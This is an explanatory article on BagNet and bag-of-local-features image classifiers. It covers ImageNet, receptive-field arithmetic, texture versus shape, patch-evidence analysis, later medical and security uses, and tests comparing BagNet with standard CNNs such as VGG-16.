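# Bag-of-local-features models and texture bias in ImageNet image classifiers

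## What an image classifier computes, and two accounts of how it does so

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of the object in it, chosen from a fixed list. The most studied classifiers are neural networks. They learn from labelled examples, and nobody writes down their rules, so researchers have to work out afterwards which properties of a picture the answer depends on. For example, a cat's fur, the outline of its ears, and the positions of its ears, eyes and legs might each be enough to identify it.

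Two findings from 2019 suggested that image classifiers rely on small details. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches of an image and ignores their positions. Other researchers reported that standard networks have a texture bias. When an image combines the shape of one thing with the surface of another, the networks mostly name the thing with that surface. Later studies of the network InceptionV1 found curve detectors, neurons that fire for curved contours of a particular orientation, which looked like steps in a more structured process. Researchers still disagree about how much these networks compute over the whole image.

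### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words. In August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). When researchers report a score "on ImageNet", they usually mean a smaller set used in an annual competition: 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept hidden. The organisers gathered the photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each one showed the named object. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

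From 2012 on, 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes were breeds of dog. All dogs have their ears, eyes and legs in much the same places, so breeds must differ largely in coat, colour, proportions and the details of the head. That alone is a reason to expect local detail to help a good deal on this benchmark.

Each image has one label, even if it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A classifier cannot tell which of the two the label names, so they allowed it five guesses. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose label is among the classifier's first five guesses, and top-1 accuracy is the share whose label is its first guess. Random guessing would score 0.5% on top-5 and 0.1% on top-1. Top-5 is much more forgiving because a classifier can score well without distinguishing similar classes. ImageNet has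 five classes of domestic cat, so a classifier that recognises cats but cannot tell a tabby from a Siamese could list all five and be marked correct on every cat image.

### From pixels to class evidence

A convolutional network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, typically 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains filters, which are small blocks of weights, often three positions wide and three high. The network places a filter over one part of the layer's input, multiplies the numbers underneath by the weights, adds the products, and usually sets a negative total to zero. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation, producing a map with high values wherever the input matches the filter. If a filter has positive weights on its left side and negative ones on its right, its map has high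 values along vertical edges with light on the left and dark on the right, such as the right edge of a white cat's ear against a dark sofa.

The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so its units can respond to combinations of edges. Each later layer likewise applies filters to the maps from the layer before it. The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly after each batch of labelled photographs, in the direction that makes the correct labels more probable.

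The region of the input image that can affect a given unit is that unit's receptive field. It grows with depth. A unit in the first layer reads 3 × 3 pixels; a unit in the second reads a 3 × 3 block of first-layer units, which together span 5 × 5 pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general formula for a network with a single path from input to output:

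$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filters in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Three layers of width 3 and stride 1 give a receptive field 7 pixels wide. If the first layer has stride 2, the receptive field becomes 11 pixels wide. BagNet's design depends on the fact that filters of width 1 do not widen the receptive field.

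Araujo and colleagues list receptive fields of 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50, the last more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image. These are upper limits. A pixel near the centre of the field has more paths to the unit than one at the rim, so it carries more weight. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that this influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve and that the effective region takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. A wide receptive field allows a network to compare distant parts of an image but doesn't guarantee that it does.

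Some layers also shrink the maps, either by using strides above 1 or by pooling, which replaces a block of neighbouring values with their maximum or average. After the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, pooling averages each map into a single number. A linear layer then computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class, called the class evidence or logit. Finally, the softmax turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that sum to one.

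The linear layer and the average can change places. Write $f_k(p)$ for the value of map $k$ at position $p$, $N$ for the number of positions, and $w_{ck}$ and $b_c$ for the weights and the constant of class $c$. Then

$$\text{logit}_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_p f_k(p) = b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \Big(\sum_k w_{ck} f_k(p)\Big)$$

On the right, each position has its own score for "tabby", and the network averages those scores. So even a standard ResNet ends by adding up evidence over positions. The kind of evidence it adds up depends on how much of the photograph affects each $f_k(p)$. If only one small patch does, the network just combines evidence from separate patches. If the entire image does, the scores could already reflect how the ears, eyes and legs fit together, and the final averaging doesn't show whether they do.

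The main alternative design, the vision transformer, cuts the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Every layer updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of all the others, so information can pass between opposite corners of the image from the first layer, without the receptive field having to grow.

### Texture, local shape and global arrangement

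Much of the argument about these networks comes from running together properties that the cat keeps apart quite well.

A tabby cat's fur is a texture, a repeated surface pattern that stays recognisable when pieces of it are moved about. The outline of its ear is local shape, meaning a contour or the outline of a part that fits within a small region. Cutting the ear into four pieces and shuffling them destroys its outline, whereas fur treated the same way still looks like tabby fur. The position of the ears above the eyes, and of the legs below the body, is global arrangement, which is how an object's parts lie relative to one another across the whole object. Some papers call it configural or holistic shape.

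A local feature is any property that can be read from a small patch, including both the fur and the ear outline. Confusion usually starts when someone shows that a classifier needs only local features and readers conclude that it needs only texture, though it may rely heavily on ears. The word "shape" causes the opposite mistake because it can mean the outline of one ear or the layout of the whole animal, and a classifier could detect the first but not the second.

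Whether a patch counts as "small" depends on the size of the cat in the frame. Russakovsky and colleagues found that in the average ImageNet class the object occupies 35.8% of the image area. In a 224-pixel image, that is equivalent to a square about 134 pixels wide, so a patch 30 pixels wide would hold an ear or an eye and not much more. But if the cat is far away, the same patch may contain all of it, and a single patch can then show the global arrangement of its parts.

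### Bags of visual words

The idea of recognising objects from unordered local features is older than the networks. It began in texture recognition, where researchers described a material by how often each of a set of small elements recurs in it. The method's name comes from an analogy with text. O'Hara and Draper (2011), in *Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval*, explain that one can represent a document by how often each dictionary word occurs in it, ignoring word order, and can represent an image the same way with a dictionary of visual words.

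Csurka, Dance and colleagues described an early classifier of this kind in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints* (2004). Their program picks out distinctive points in an image and describes the patch around each with 128 numbers, which record how strongly brightness changes in eight directions in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid. To make the vocabulary, a clustering algorithm groups similar descriptions from the training images, and each group becomes one word. They settled on 1,000 words. For a new image, the program assigns each patch to the nearest word and counts how often each word occurs. An ordinary classifier then categorizes the image from these 1,000 counts alone.

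One of the two classifiers they tried, naive Bayes, shows clearly what such a system can and cannot take into account. It treats the words in an image as independent draws given the class. Taking logarithms of its formula gives the score

$$\text{score}_c = \log P(c) + \sum_v n_v \log P(v \mid c)$$

where $n_v$ is the count of word $v$ and $P(v \mid c)$ is how common that word is in images of class $c$. The score is linear in the counts. A patch of fur adds the same amount to "cat" whether or not there is an ear in the picture, and wherever the ear is. With seven classes to choose from, this rule was right for 80% of trees, 76% of faces, 73% of bikes and 44% of buildings.

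Because the descriptions record the directions of edges, a visual word may well collect pointed outlines, like the tip of an ear, rather than a texture. Csurka and colleagues also warn that their words do not necessarily have a meaning such as "eyes" or "car wheels".

Other researchers did use position. *Local Features and Kernels for Classification of Texture and Object Categories* (Zhang et al., 2007) contrasts the orderless methods with parts-and-shape models, which represent both the appearance of an object's parts and the spatial relations between them. These models required a lot of computation. One that Csurka and colleagues discuss took days to learn several categories, even with only six patches per model. The spatial pyramid, which O'Hara and Draper also describe, was a compromise that required less computation. It divides the image into quarters, then divides the quarters again,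 and keeps separate counts for each region, so the classifier can distinguish ears in the top half from ears in the bottom half.

According to Brendel and Bethge, this family of methods reached about 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. That fits the competition's records, where the 2011 winner had a top-5 error of 25.8%. This entry came from the Xerox laboratory where Csurka's group had worked, and it used a richer representation than plain counts but still started from local patches. A convolutional network won in 2012, and nearly all the 2013 entries were convolutional networks.

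### Two accounts of what the networks do

One account is that the networks won because they recognize objects by building them up from simpler features. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) gave the standard version in a review article in *Nature*. The first layer detects edges, the second detects particular arrangements of edges, the third combines these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. For the cat, edges would form the triangle of an ear, two ears above two eyes would form a head, and a head joined to a body with legs would form a cat.

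*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) adds a stronger claim, that one can work out the procedure by reading the network's weights. It calls a set of features inside a network, together with the weights that connect them, a circuit. For example, a cat-head unit might have positive weights from ear units in the upper part of its window and from eye units lower down. Anyone who knows what those units detect could then state the rule in a sentence and predict the effect of editing a weight.

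The other account is that the networks are a better bag of visual words. On this view, they use the same strategy as the older bag-of-words models, but training has found better words than clustering did and better weights for them. The decision would rest on what Brendel and Bethge call "a large number of relatively weak and local statistical regularities". Forty patches of striped fur, a slit pupil and a pointed tip would each raise the logit for "tabby" a little, and the sum would be enough for the network to choose that label.

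The two accounts partly overlap. A network may combine edges and curves into an ear detector, in a way one could write down, and then add that detector's output to the evidence for a class. Olah and colleagues point out that a network could detect a dog's head from a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, largely regardless of where each one is. Finding layered structure inside a network therefore does not settle whether it uses global arrangement. The accounts differ mainly on the scale at which the network stops combining features into larger ones and starts adding up evidence.

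### What each account predicts

Shuffling tiles cut from the photograph of the cat leaves a strict bag-of-features model's logits unchanged, provided the local features survive the cutting. A network that relies on the ears being above the eyes loses evidence for "cat", though it may still detect each ear. Both kinds of classifier do worse if the tiles are smaller than an ear, so the test is informative when each tile is big enough to hold a part but too small to hold the whole animal. Even then the test is imperfect, because cutting destroys features near the seams and adds straight edges that were not in the photograph. Brendel and Bethge also note that overlapping receptive fields make it hard to scramble an image while keeping its feature counts the same.

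Now suppose the cat keeps its outline but has pineapple rind in place of fur. A network that builds objects from contours and parts should still classify it as a cat, since the ears and the layout are intact. A network that adds up local cues could predict either "cat" or "pineapple", depending on its weights. The fur no longer contributes and the rind counts towards "pineapple", but the ear outlines are local features too, and they still count towards "cat". Swapping textures therefore tests texture against both local and global shape, so a classifier that ignores global arrangement could still predict "cat" from the ears.

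Masking gives the most exact prediction. Say that covering the ears lowers the logit for "cat" by 2 and covering the legs lowers it by 1. In a bag-of-features model with a linear classifier, covering both must lower it by 3, because each patch contributes the same amount whatever else is in view. Brendel and Bethge state this as an equation: for an image $x$ and changes $\delta_i$ to separate parts of it,

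$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the logit. It holds as long as the changes lie further apart than the width of one patch, since otherwise a single patch could contain two of them. It holds for logits only, because the softmax that produces the probabilities is not linear. Their illustration of the consequence is a picture of five loose wheels and nothing else, which for such a model contains more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

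If a network combines parts, the effects of masking them separately should not add up to the effect of masking them together. Covering one ear might lower the class score only slightly while the other ear is visible, and covering both might lower it by far more than twice as much. But this does not prove that the network uses how the parts are arranged. A classifier could raise the score when fur and a pointed ear occur together anywhere in the picture. Its masking effects would not add up, but shuffling the parts would leave its answer unchanged.

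## BagNet: classifying ImageNet from small patches

Brendel and Bethge built BagNet to test how well a network can classify images using only local evidence. BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its filters narrowed, so that each unit in its last convolutional layer depends on one small square of the photograph. The network scores every square separately and averages the scores. Its three versions, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, are named for the width of the square in pixels.

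Before BagNet, *Patchnet* (2017) introduced a network for two-class problems. It classifies small image patches one by one and averages the decisions. Smaller patches led to more errors but made it easier to see which features the network had learned. BagNet applied the same approach to ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Keeping the receptive field small

ResNet-50 has a short opening stage followed by 16 blocks in four groups. Each block has a layer of 3 × 3 filters between two layers of 1 × 1 filters. A 3 × 3 filter combines neighbouring positions and so widens the receptive field, while a 1 × 1 filter only combines the different feature maps at a single position. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters. In BagNet-33, only the first block of each group keeps its 3 × 3 filters, according to *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025).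 BagNet-33 also has a narrower opening stage, with a 1 × 1 layer and a 3 × 3 layer in place of ResNet-50's 7 × 7 filters and pooling layer.

That leaves five layers that widen the receptive field: the one in the opening, with stride 1, and one in each group, with strides 2, 2, 2 and 1. In the general formula for receptive fields, a layer of width 3 adds twice the product of all the strides before it, so

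$$r = 1 + 2\,(1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 33$$

Narrowing the last of these layers removes the 8 and gives 17. Narrowing the last two gives 9.

The strides multiply to 8, so neighbouring patches start 8 pixels apart and overlap. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) count 26 × 26 patches for BagNet-17, or 676 per image, in *PatchGuard*. The same arithmetic gives 24 × 24, or 576, for BagNet-33. Brendel and Bethge's published code processes the whole image at once, and the narrow filters make the result equivalent to processing each patch by itself. The dense grid slows the network to about 155 images a second, against 570 for ResNet-50, which shrinks its feature maps more.

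A 17-pixel patch covers 0.6% of the area of a 224-pixel image, and a 33-pixel patch covers 2.2%. The object in an average ImageNet class fills about 36% of the picture, so a 33-pixel patch typically covers around a sixteenth of the object.

### From patches to a label

For each patch, the convolutional layers produce a feature vector of 2,048 numbers. A linear layer turns this vector into class evidence, one score for each of the 1,000 classes. Write $x_p$ for the pixels of patch $p$, $g$ for the function that the convolutional layers compute, $N$ for the number of patches, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ for the weights and the constant of class $c$. The evidence from one patch and the logit for the whole image are

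$$e_c(p) = w_c \cdot g(x_p) + b_c, \qquad \text{logit}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p e_c(p)$$

Averaging the feature vectors first and then applying the linear layer, as ResNet-50 does, would give the same logit because both steps are linear. With a nonlinear step in between, the order could matter. For example, if the network set negative scores to zero before averaging, scores of −2 and 2 would average to 1, whereas averaging them first would give 0.

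In BagNet, unlike ResNet-50, $g$ takes only the pixels of one patch. Apart from the constant, patch $p$ contributes exactly $w_c \cdot g(x_p)/N$ to the logit, whatever the rest of the photograph contains. Brendel and Bethge contrast this with class activation maps, an earlier method that draws similar heatmaps from a standard network. In those maps, the score at each position can depend on the whole image, so a high score over the cat's ear may come from pixels elsewhere.

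As a toy example, suppose a photograph has four patches, each with two features instead of 2,048, and there are two classes. The weights are (2, 1) for "tabby" and (−1, 2) for "Siamese", and the constants are zero.

| Patch | Features | Evidence for "tabby" | Evidence for "Siamese" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped fur | (3, 0) | 6 | −3 |
| Tip of an ear | (1, 2) | 4 | 3 |
| Eye | (0, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| Sofa | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
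| Average | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |

Averaging the evidence columns gives logits of 3 and 1. Applying the weights to the average features gives the same logits, 2 + 1 = 3 and −1 + 2 = 1. The softmax turns these logits into a probability of 88% for "tabby".

If the patches are shuffled so that the eye is above the ear and the fur is where the sofa was, the rows of the table change order but the averages stay the same. The network therefore still predicts "tabby" with 88% probability. If a second piece of sofa replaces the fur, the logit for "tabby" falls by 6/4 to 1.5 and the one for "Siamese" rises by 3/4 to 1.75, so the prediction changes to "Siamese". The fur's row alone is enough to calculate both logit changes.

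BagNet's output does not depend on the order of its patches, but rearranging tiles cut from a real photograph only approximately preserves that output, because the patches overlap and some cross the cuts. If someone cuts a 224-pixel image into quarters and rearranges them, 400 of BagNet-33's 576 patches lie wholly inside a quarter and contribute the same evidence as before. The other 176 straddle a cut, so their contents change.

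### How accurate it is

Brendel and Bethge reported a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% for BagNet-17, about the level of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. BagNet-33 reached 87.6%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports top-1 accuracies of 41.4% for BagNet-9, 55.1% for BagNet-17 and 61.3% for BagNet-33. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports 76.2% top-1 and 93.0% top-5 for a standard ResNet-50.

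On these figures, BagNet-33 trails ResNet-50 by 15 points on top-1 accuracy and by a little over 5 points on top-5. It makes about 1.6 times as many top-1 errors as ResNet-50 and nearly 1.8 times as many top-5 errors. BagNet-17 trails ResNet-50 by 21 points on top-1.

Part of the top-1 gap may come from low numerical precision. berenslab's *BagNets v2*, an updated version of the code, traces the problem to layers in the original networks whose weights are almost zero. These layers contribute nothing useful, but they add noise at low precision. The original BagNet-33 scored 66.7% top-1 with 32-bit numbers, 64.2% in a faster format that many graphics chips use by default, and only 58.0% with a mixture that includes 16-bit numbers. At full precision, the gap to ResNet-50 is closer to 10 points. The laboratory also retrained all three BagNet sizes without these layers, and the retrained BagNet-33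 scored 65.5% at every precision.

| Network | Patch as share of image | Top-1, original | Top-1, retrained | Top-5, original | Top-5, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.2% | 41.4% | 46.1% | | 70.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 0.6% | 55.1% | 58.3% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 61.3% | 65.5% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 76.2% | | 93.0% | |

The older bag-of-features methods reached 75% top-5 accuracy. ResNet-50 improved on that by 18 points, and BagNet-33 improved on it by 12.6 points while ignoring where its patches lie in the image. So better local features are enough to produce most of the improvement in top-5 accuracy.

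Larger patches close much of the remaining gap. In *Saccader*, Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019) trained a slightly modified BagNet with 77-pixel patches, each covering 12% of the image. It classified 72.0% of a sample of 3,906 validation images correctly, compared with 76.7% for their own version of ResNet-50. But a 77-pixel patch can contain a cat's whole head, or the whole cat if it appears small in the image, so the features are much less local than those from 17-pixel patches.

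### What the patches contain

BagNet's training uses only a label for each whole photograph, which doesn't show which patches contain the object. Any patch that appears more often with one label than with others can therefore become evidence for that label.

Brendel and Bethge searched all the validation images for the patches with the most evidence for a given class. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, many of these patches show fingers against a greenish background. People who catch a tench often hold it up for a photo, so fingers are good evidence of the fish in ImageNet. For book jackets the main evidence is text, for flamingos it is beaks, and for grooms it is the place where the suit meets the neck.

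They also collected the patches that counted most strongly towards a class in photographs with a different label, and these explain many of the mistakes. Text on T-shirts and websites counts towards "book jacket", storks' beaks count towards "flamingo", and typewriter keys count towards "handheld computer". BagNet-33 predicted "Granny Smith", a green apple, for a picture of a cleaver because of some pieces of cucumber, whose curved green edge looks like an apple through a 33-pixel window.

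These patches are extreme cases, since each is among the seven strongest out of many thousands. The heatmaps of whole images are a better guide to ordinary decisions. In ten randomly chosen images, most of the evidence lay along the outlines of objects or on distinctive details, such as the glowing edges of a carved pumpkin. For animals, the eyes and legs mattered, while the forest behind a deer contributed almost nothing. BagNet therefore uses more than texture. Much of its evidence is local shape, and some, like the fingers, comes from outside the object.

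Brendel and Bethge then tested whether the strength of the evidence in each patch matters. They chose a threshold $t$ and replaced every patch's score with 1 if it was above the threshold and 0 if it was below. The network then simply counts patches:

$$\text{count}_c = \sum_p \mathbf{1}\big[e_c(p) > t\big]$$

At the best thresholds, top-5 accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points, so BagNet-33 can keep most of its accuracy by counting patches, without relying on a few very strong ones. The choice of threshold still matters. In the toy example, "tabby" wins by three patches to two with a threshold of 1, but with a threshold of 2.5 the eye no longer counts for "tabby" and the two classes tie.

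This may hold less well for the smaller versions. Xiang and colleagues ran a related test on ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. They set negative evidence to zero, which alone made almost no difference, and capped positive evidence at 5. BagNet-33 lost 3 points of accuracy, BagNet-17 lost 8 and BagNet-9 lost almost 19. Their explanation is that few very small patches indicate the right class on their own, so those that do need high scores to outweigh the rest.

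The heatmaps show exactly how much each patch contributes, but not why. A patch of 33 × 33 pixels consists of 3,267 numbers, and the function $g$ that processes them is still a deep network with millions of weights. If a patch with fingers in it counts towards "tench", the fingers may be responsible, but so may the green water between them. Brendel and Bethge therefore use "interpretability" only for the way the network combines evidence from patches into a decision.

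### Sufficient features and the features a network uses

BagNet shows that local features are sufficient to classify most of ImageNet, at least by top-5 accuracy. The dataset's photographs and labels therefore contain enough local regularities for a classifier to do well without using the positions of features. Brendel and Bethge suggest using BagNets to set a lower bound on how well a task can be done at a given patch size. It is a lower bound because a better design or better training might achieve higher accuracy with the same patches.

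BagNet's accuracy doesn't show that other networks classify ImageNet the same way. A photograph of a cat contains local features, such as fur and ear tips, and also their arrangement, with ears above eyes above legs. If either is enough for the label, a network that uses the arrangement will score well on the same images that BagNet gets right. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* illustrates this with a network trained on images where stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could learn to distinguish the shapes or the positions, and either would give perfect answers on test images that follow the same pattern. It had learned the positions, which the researchers could see only when they put the stars and moons somewhere else.

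Brendel and Bethge argue that standard networks are largely better-tuned bag-of-features classifiers. BagNet's accuracy shows that this is possible but can't prove it. Their evidence comes from separate experiments that compare BagNet with standard networks such as VGG-16.

The gap in accuracy between BagNet-33 and ResNet-50 is just as hard to interpret. ResNet-50 can also use local features larger than 33 pixels and respond to combinations of features wherever they are, so the gap of 10 or 15 points doesn't measure the share of images that require global arrangement. The 77-pixel BagNet suggests that larger features account for a good part of the difference. The gap may also understate how often ResNet-50 uses global arrangement, because it might do so on images that BagNet classifies correctly by other means. Total scores can't show which features a network uses, so researchers have to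 change the images and see how its predictions change.

BagNet is a valuable control because its limits are known in advance. Doshi and colleagues, for instance, used it in a test of global arrangement, where it scored close to chance.

### Later uses

Several groups adopted BagNet because its evidence can be traced to specific parts of an image. The Saccader network of Elsayed and colleagues uses a 77-pixel BagNet to describe the patches of an image and a second component to choose a few of them, then classifies the image from those patches alone. The most accurate version passes six patches from a higher-resolution image to a more powerful classifier, and it reached 75.0% top-1 accuracy using less than 30% of the image. However, the component that chooses the patches has access to the whole image, so the reasons for its choices remain unclear.

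Xiang and colleagues used BagNet for security. An attacker can make a network misclassify a photograph by adding a small square of specially chosen pixels. When they covered 3% of each image with such a square, ResNet-50 got 99.9% of ImageNet images wrong, partly because most of its final units have the square in their receptive field. In BagNet-17 the damage has a strict limit. For a square $p$ pixels wide, patches $r$ pixels wide and a spacing of $s$, it reaches at most

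$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

patches in each direction. A square that covers 1% of the image is about 22 pixels wide, so it can affect at most 5 × 5 of the 676 patches. For each class, PatchGuard finds the block of that size with the most evidence and leaves it out of the sum. An attacker who adds a lot of false evidence in one place therefore loses it again. With this method they could prove for 32.3% of ImageNet images that no square of that size, anywhere in the picture, would cause a wrong answer. An earlier defence that merely limited the evidence from each BagNet patch managed 13.4%. The price is ordinary accuracy, which was 55.1% on images without an attack.

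BagNet is most often applied in medicine, where a doctor may want to check which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. *Deep Learning Under the Microscope* (2019) adapted it to microscope images of tissue, where labels apply to whole images and the aim is to trace a decision back to individual patches. In *Is Texture Predictive for Age and Sex in Brain MRI?* (2019), Pawlowski and Glocker built a three-dimensional version for brain scans. Using cubes 9 millimetres wide, it estimated people's ages with an average error of 5.5 years, compared with 3.9 years for a network with a receptive field of 177 millimetres. For sex, accuracy was 83.2% with the small cubes and 80.9% with the large field, a difference of three people in a test set of 131. Pawlowski and Glocker take the result as evidence about texture, although a 9-millimetre cube can also contain local shape. The maps of local evidence were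 hard to interpret, and for age a few extreme local values dominated the average.

*This actually looks like that*, by Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, introduces Proto-BagNet, a model designed to make the patch scores easier to understand. It detects drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina. The model compares each 33-pixel patch with ten prototypes, which are patches from training images, five for healthy eyes and five for diseased ones. The score for a class depends on the five closest matches to each of its prototypes. An eye specialist who saw the five disease prototypes without context described all of them as kinds of drusen. In 40 test images that she annotated, 84% of the regions that best matched the disease prototypes contained drusen.

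Proto-BagNet classified 96.8% of 498 test images correctly (16 errors), compared with 98.8% for a plain BagNet (6 errors) and 99.4% for ResNet-50 (3 errors). Drusen suit the method well because they are small enough to fit inside a patch. Prototypes also leave part of the original problem unsolved, since a deep network still determines which patches count as similar. Brendel and Bethge had made this objection to earlier prototype networks, arguing that two images can have similar feature vectors without sharing anything a person would recognise.

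Some recent designs give the network access to the rest of the image again. The muscle-disease classifier combines BagNet-33 with a second branch for global information. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) adds a transformer's attention to a BagNet for photographs of the retina. This improved classification and helped the heatmaps locate signs of disease more precisely. For grading the severity of macular degeneration, however, a version built on a ResNet, which has a larger receptive field, did better than the BagNet version. Attention also weakens the guarantee that made BagNet attractive, because the score at one position can now depend on distant pixels.

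## How closely standard networks resemble BagNet

BagNet's accuracy shows how well a network can classify images using only small patches. To find out whether ordinary networks work the same way, Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. The number in each network's name is its number of layers. In VGG-16, each layer feeds only the next. ResNets also have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. In a DenseNet, each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers in its group. There is no agreed measure of how similar two networks' decisions are, so Brendel and Bethge ran five separate tests.

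### Agreement in scores and errors

The simplest test compares logits. The Pearson correlation between two sets of numbers is 1 when their paired values lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. VGG-16's logits correlate at 0.70 with those of BagNet-9, 0.79 with BagNet-17 and 0.88 with BagNet-33. A linear formula could therefore predict about 77% (0.88²) of the variation in VGG-16's logits from BagNet-33's.

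However, both networks learned from the same photographs and labels, so their scores would agree to some extent even if one recognised cats by their fur and the other by the layout of the face. The correlation between VGG-16 and another standard network would be a useful baseline. Brendel and Bethge call the figures only a first hint, because they don't show how the networks compute their scores.

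Similar errors are also weak evidence that standard networks work like BagNet, because some images are easy or hard for almost any classifier. Brendel and Bethge plotted BagNet-33's top-5 accuracy on each ImageNet class against that of a standard network, and found that the networks had trouble with much the same classes. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) examined eleven models chosen to be very different, including BagNet-33, ResNet-152 and a vision transformer. At least ten of the eleven were right on 46.0% of the validation images, and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%. With these images removed, agreement between many pairs of models fell close to the level expected by chance.

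When shown a pair of images, people could pick the one that was easier for a network 81% of the time. The hard images more often contained several kinds of object or showed something in an unusual way. Similar errors are therefore weak evidence of similar methods. Similar accuracy on each class is even weaker evidence, because two networks can both get 40 of a class's 50 validation images right while failing on different ones.

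### Texturised images

To test whether a network ignores the positions of the parts of a photograph, Brendel and Bethge used the texture synthesis algorithm from *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015). They didn't cut the photograph into pieces and shuffle them because cutting damages the features at the seams.

The algorithm first passes a photograph through VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. Write $F^l_{ik}$ for the value of feature map $i$ at position $k$ in layer $l$. The layer's Gram matrix has one entry for each pair of maps:

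$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_k F^l_{ik} F^l_{jk}$$

An entry in the Gram matrix is large when two maps have high values at the same positions. The entry is a sum over all positions, so it does not show which positions those were. Suppose a map for stripes has the values (3, 1, 0, 0) at four positions and a map for ear tips has (0, 2, 0, 1). The stripes entry is 9 + 1 = 10, the ear entry is 4 + 1 = 5, and the entry for the pair is 1 × 2 = 2. Shuffling the positions the same way in both maps leaves all three entries unchanged. Shuffling only the ear map can change the pair's entry, so the matrix does preserve information about whether stripes and ear tips occurred together.

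The algorithm then starts from an image of random noise and computes its Gram matrices $\hat G^l$ in the same way. It repeatedly adjusts the pixels, leaving the network's weights alone, to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \frac{w_l}{4N_l^2M_l^2} \sum_{i,j}\big(G^l_{ij} - \hat G^l_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $N_l$ is the number of maps in layer $l$, $M_l$ the number of positions and $w_l$ the weight given to the layer. For a photograph of a cat, the result has fur, eyes and ears, but in the wrong places.

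VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1% on the original photographs to 79.4% on the texturised ones (probably top-5 accuracy, given how high the scores are). Its error rate roughly doubled, but it still identified most of the objects. Brendel and Bethge say the scrambling makes the task much harder for people, and they illustrate this with example images.

This result partly follows from the method, which generates images that match a VGG network's own features. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer, and it reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the full network. The matrix therefore holds nearly all the information VGG-19 uses to name the object, and any image that reproduces the matrix will keep that information. The method does not guarantee that the network's final layers can still use it. In VGG-16, these layers have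 a separate weight for each feature at each position, so training could have made them treat an ear as evidence only near the top of the picture. The modest fall in accuracy suggests that this mostly did not happen.

The texturised images are also less scrambled than a comparison with BagNet requires. The original algorithm matches layers up to the fourth pooling layer of VGG-19. A unit there has a theoretical receptive field 124 pixels wide, nearly as wide as the object in an average ImageNet class. A texturised cat may therefore keep its ears above its eyes while its head and legs end up separated. Some absolute position information also survives. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a yellow box in the corner of one photograph stayed near that corner in the synthesised images, because some feature maps respond to the image's borders.

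However, matching Gram matrices can change the output even of a classifier that ignores position entirely. BagNet averages its features, and the Gram matrix does not determine the average. Maps with values (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both have a sum of squares of 16, but their averages are 2 and 1. Some of VGG-16's 11-point loss may come from such changes in the average, so the loss does not measure how much the network relies on global arrangement.

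The test covers only VGG networks because the synthesis works poorly with ResNets and DenseNets. Brendel and Bethge suggest the reason may be that deeper networks combine distant parts of an image more strongly. Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, found a different cause when studying style transfer, which uses the same Gram matrices to render one image in the style of another. Residual connections produce a few very large feature values that dominate the matrices, so the algorithm copies a few patterns and neglects the rest.

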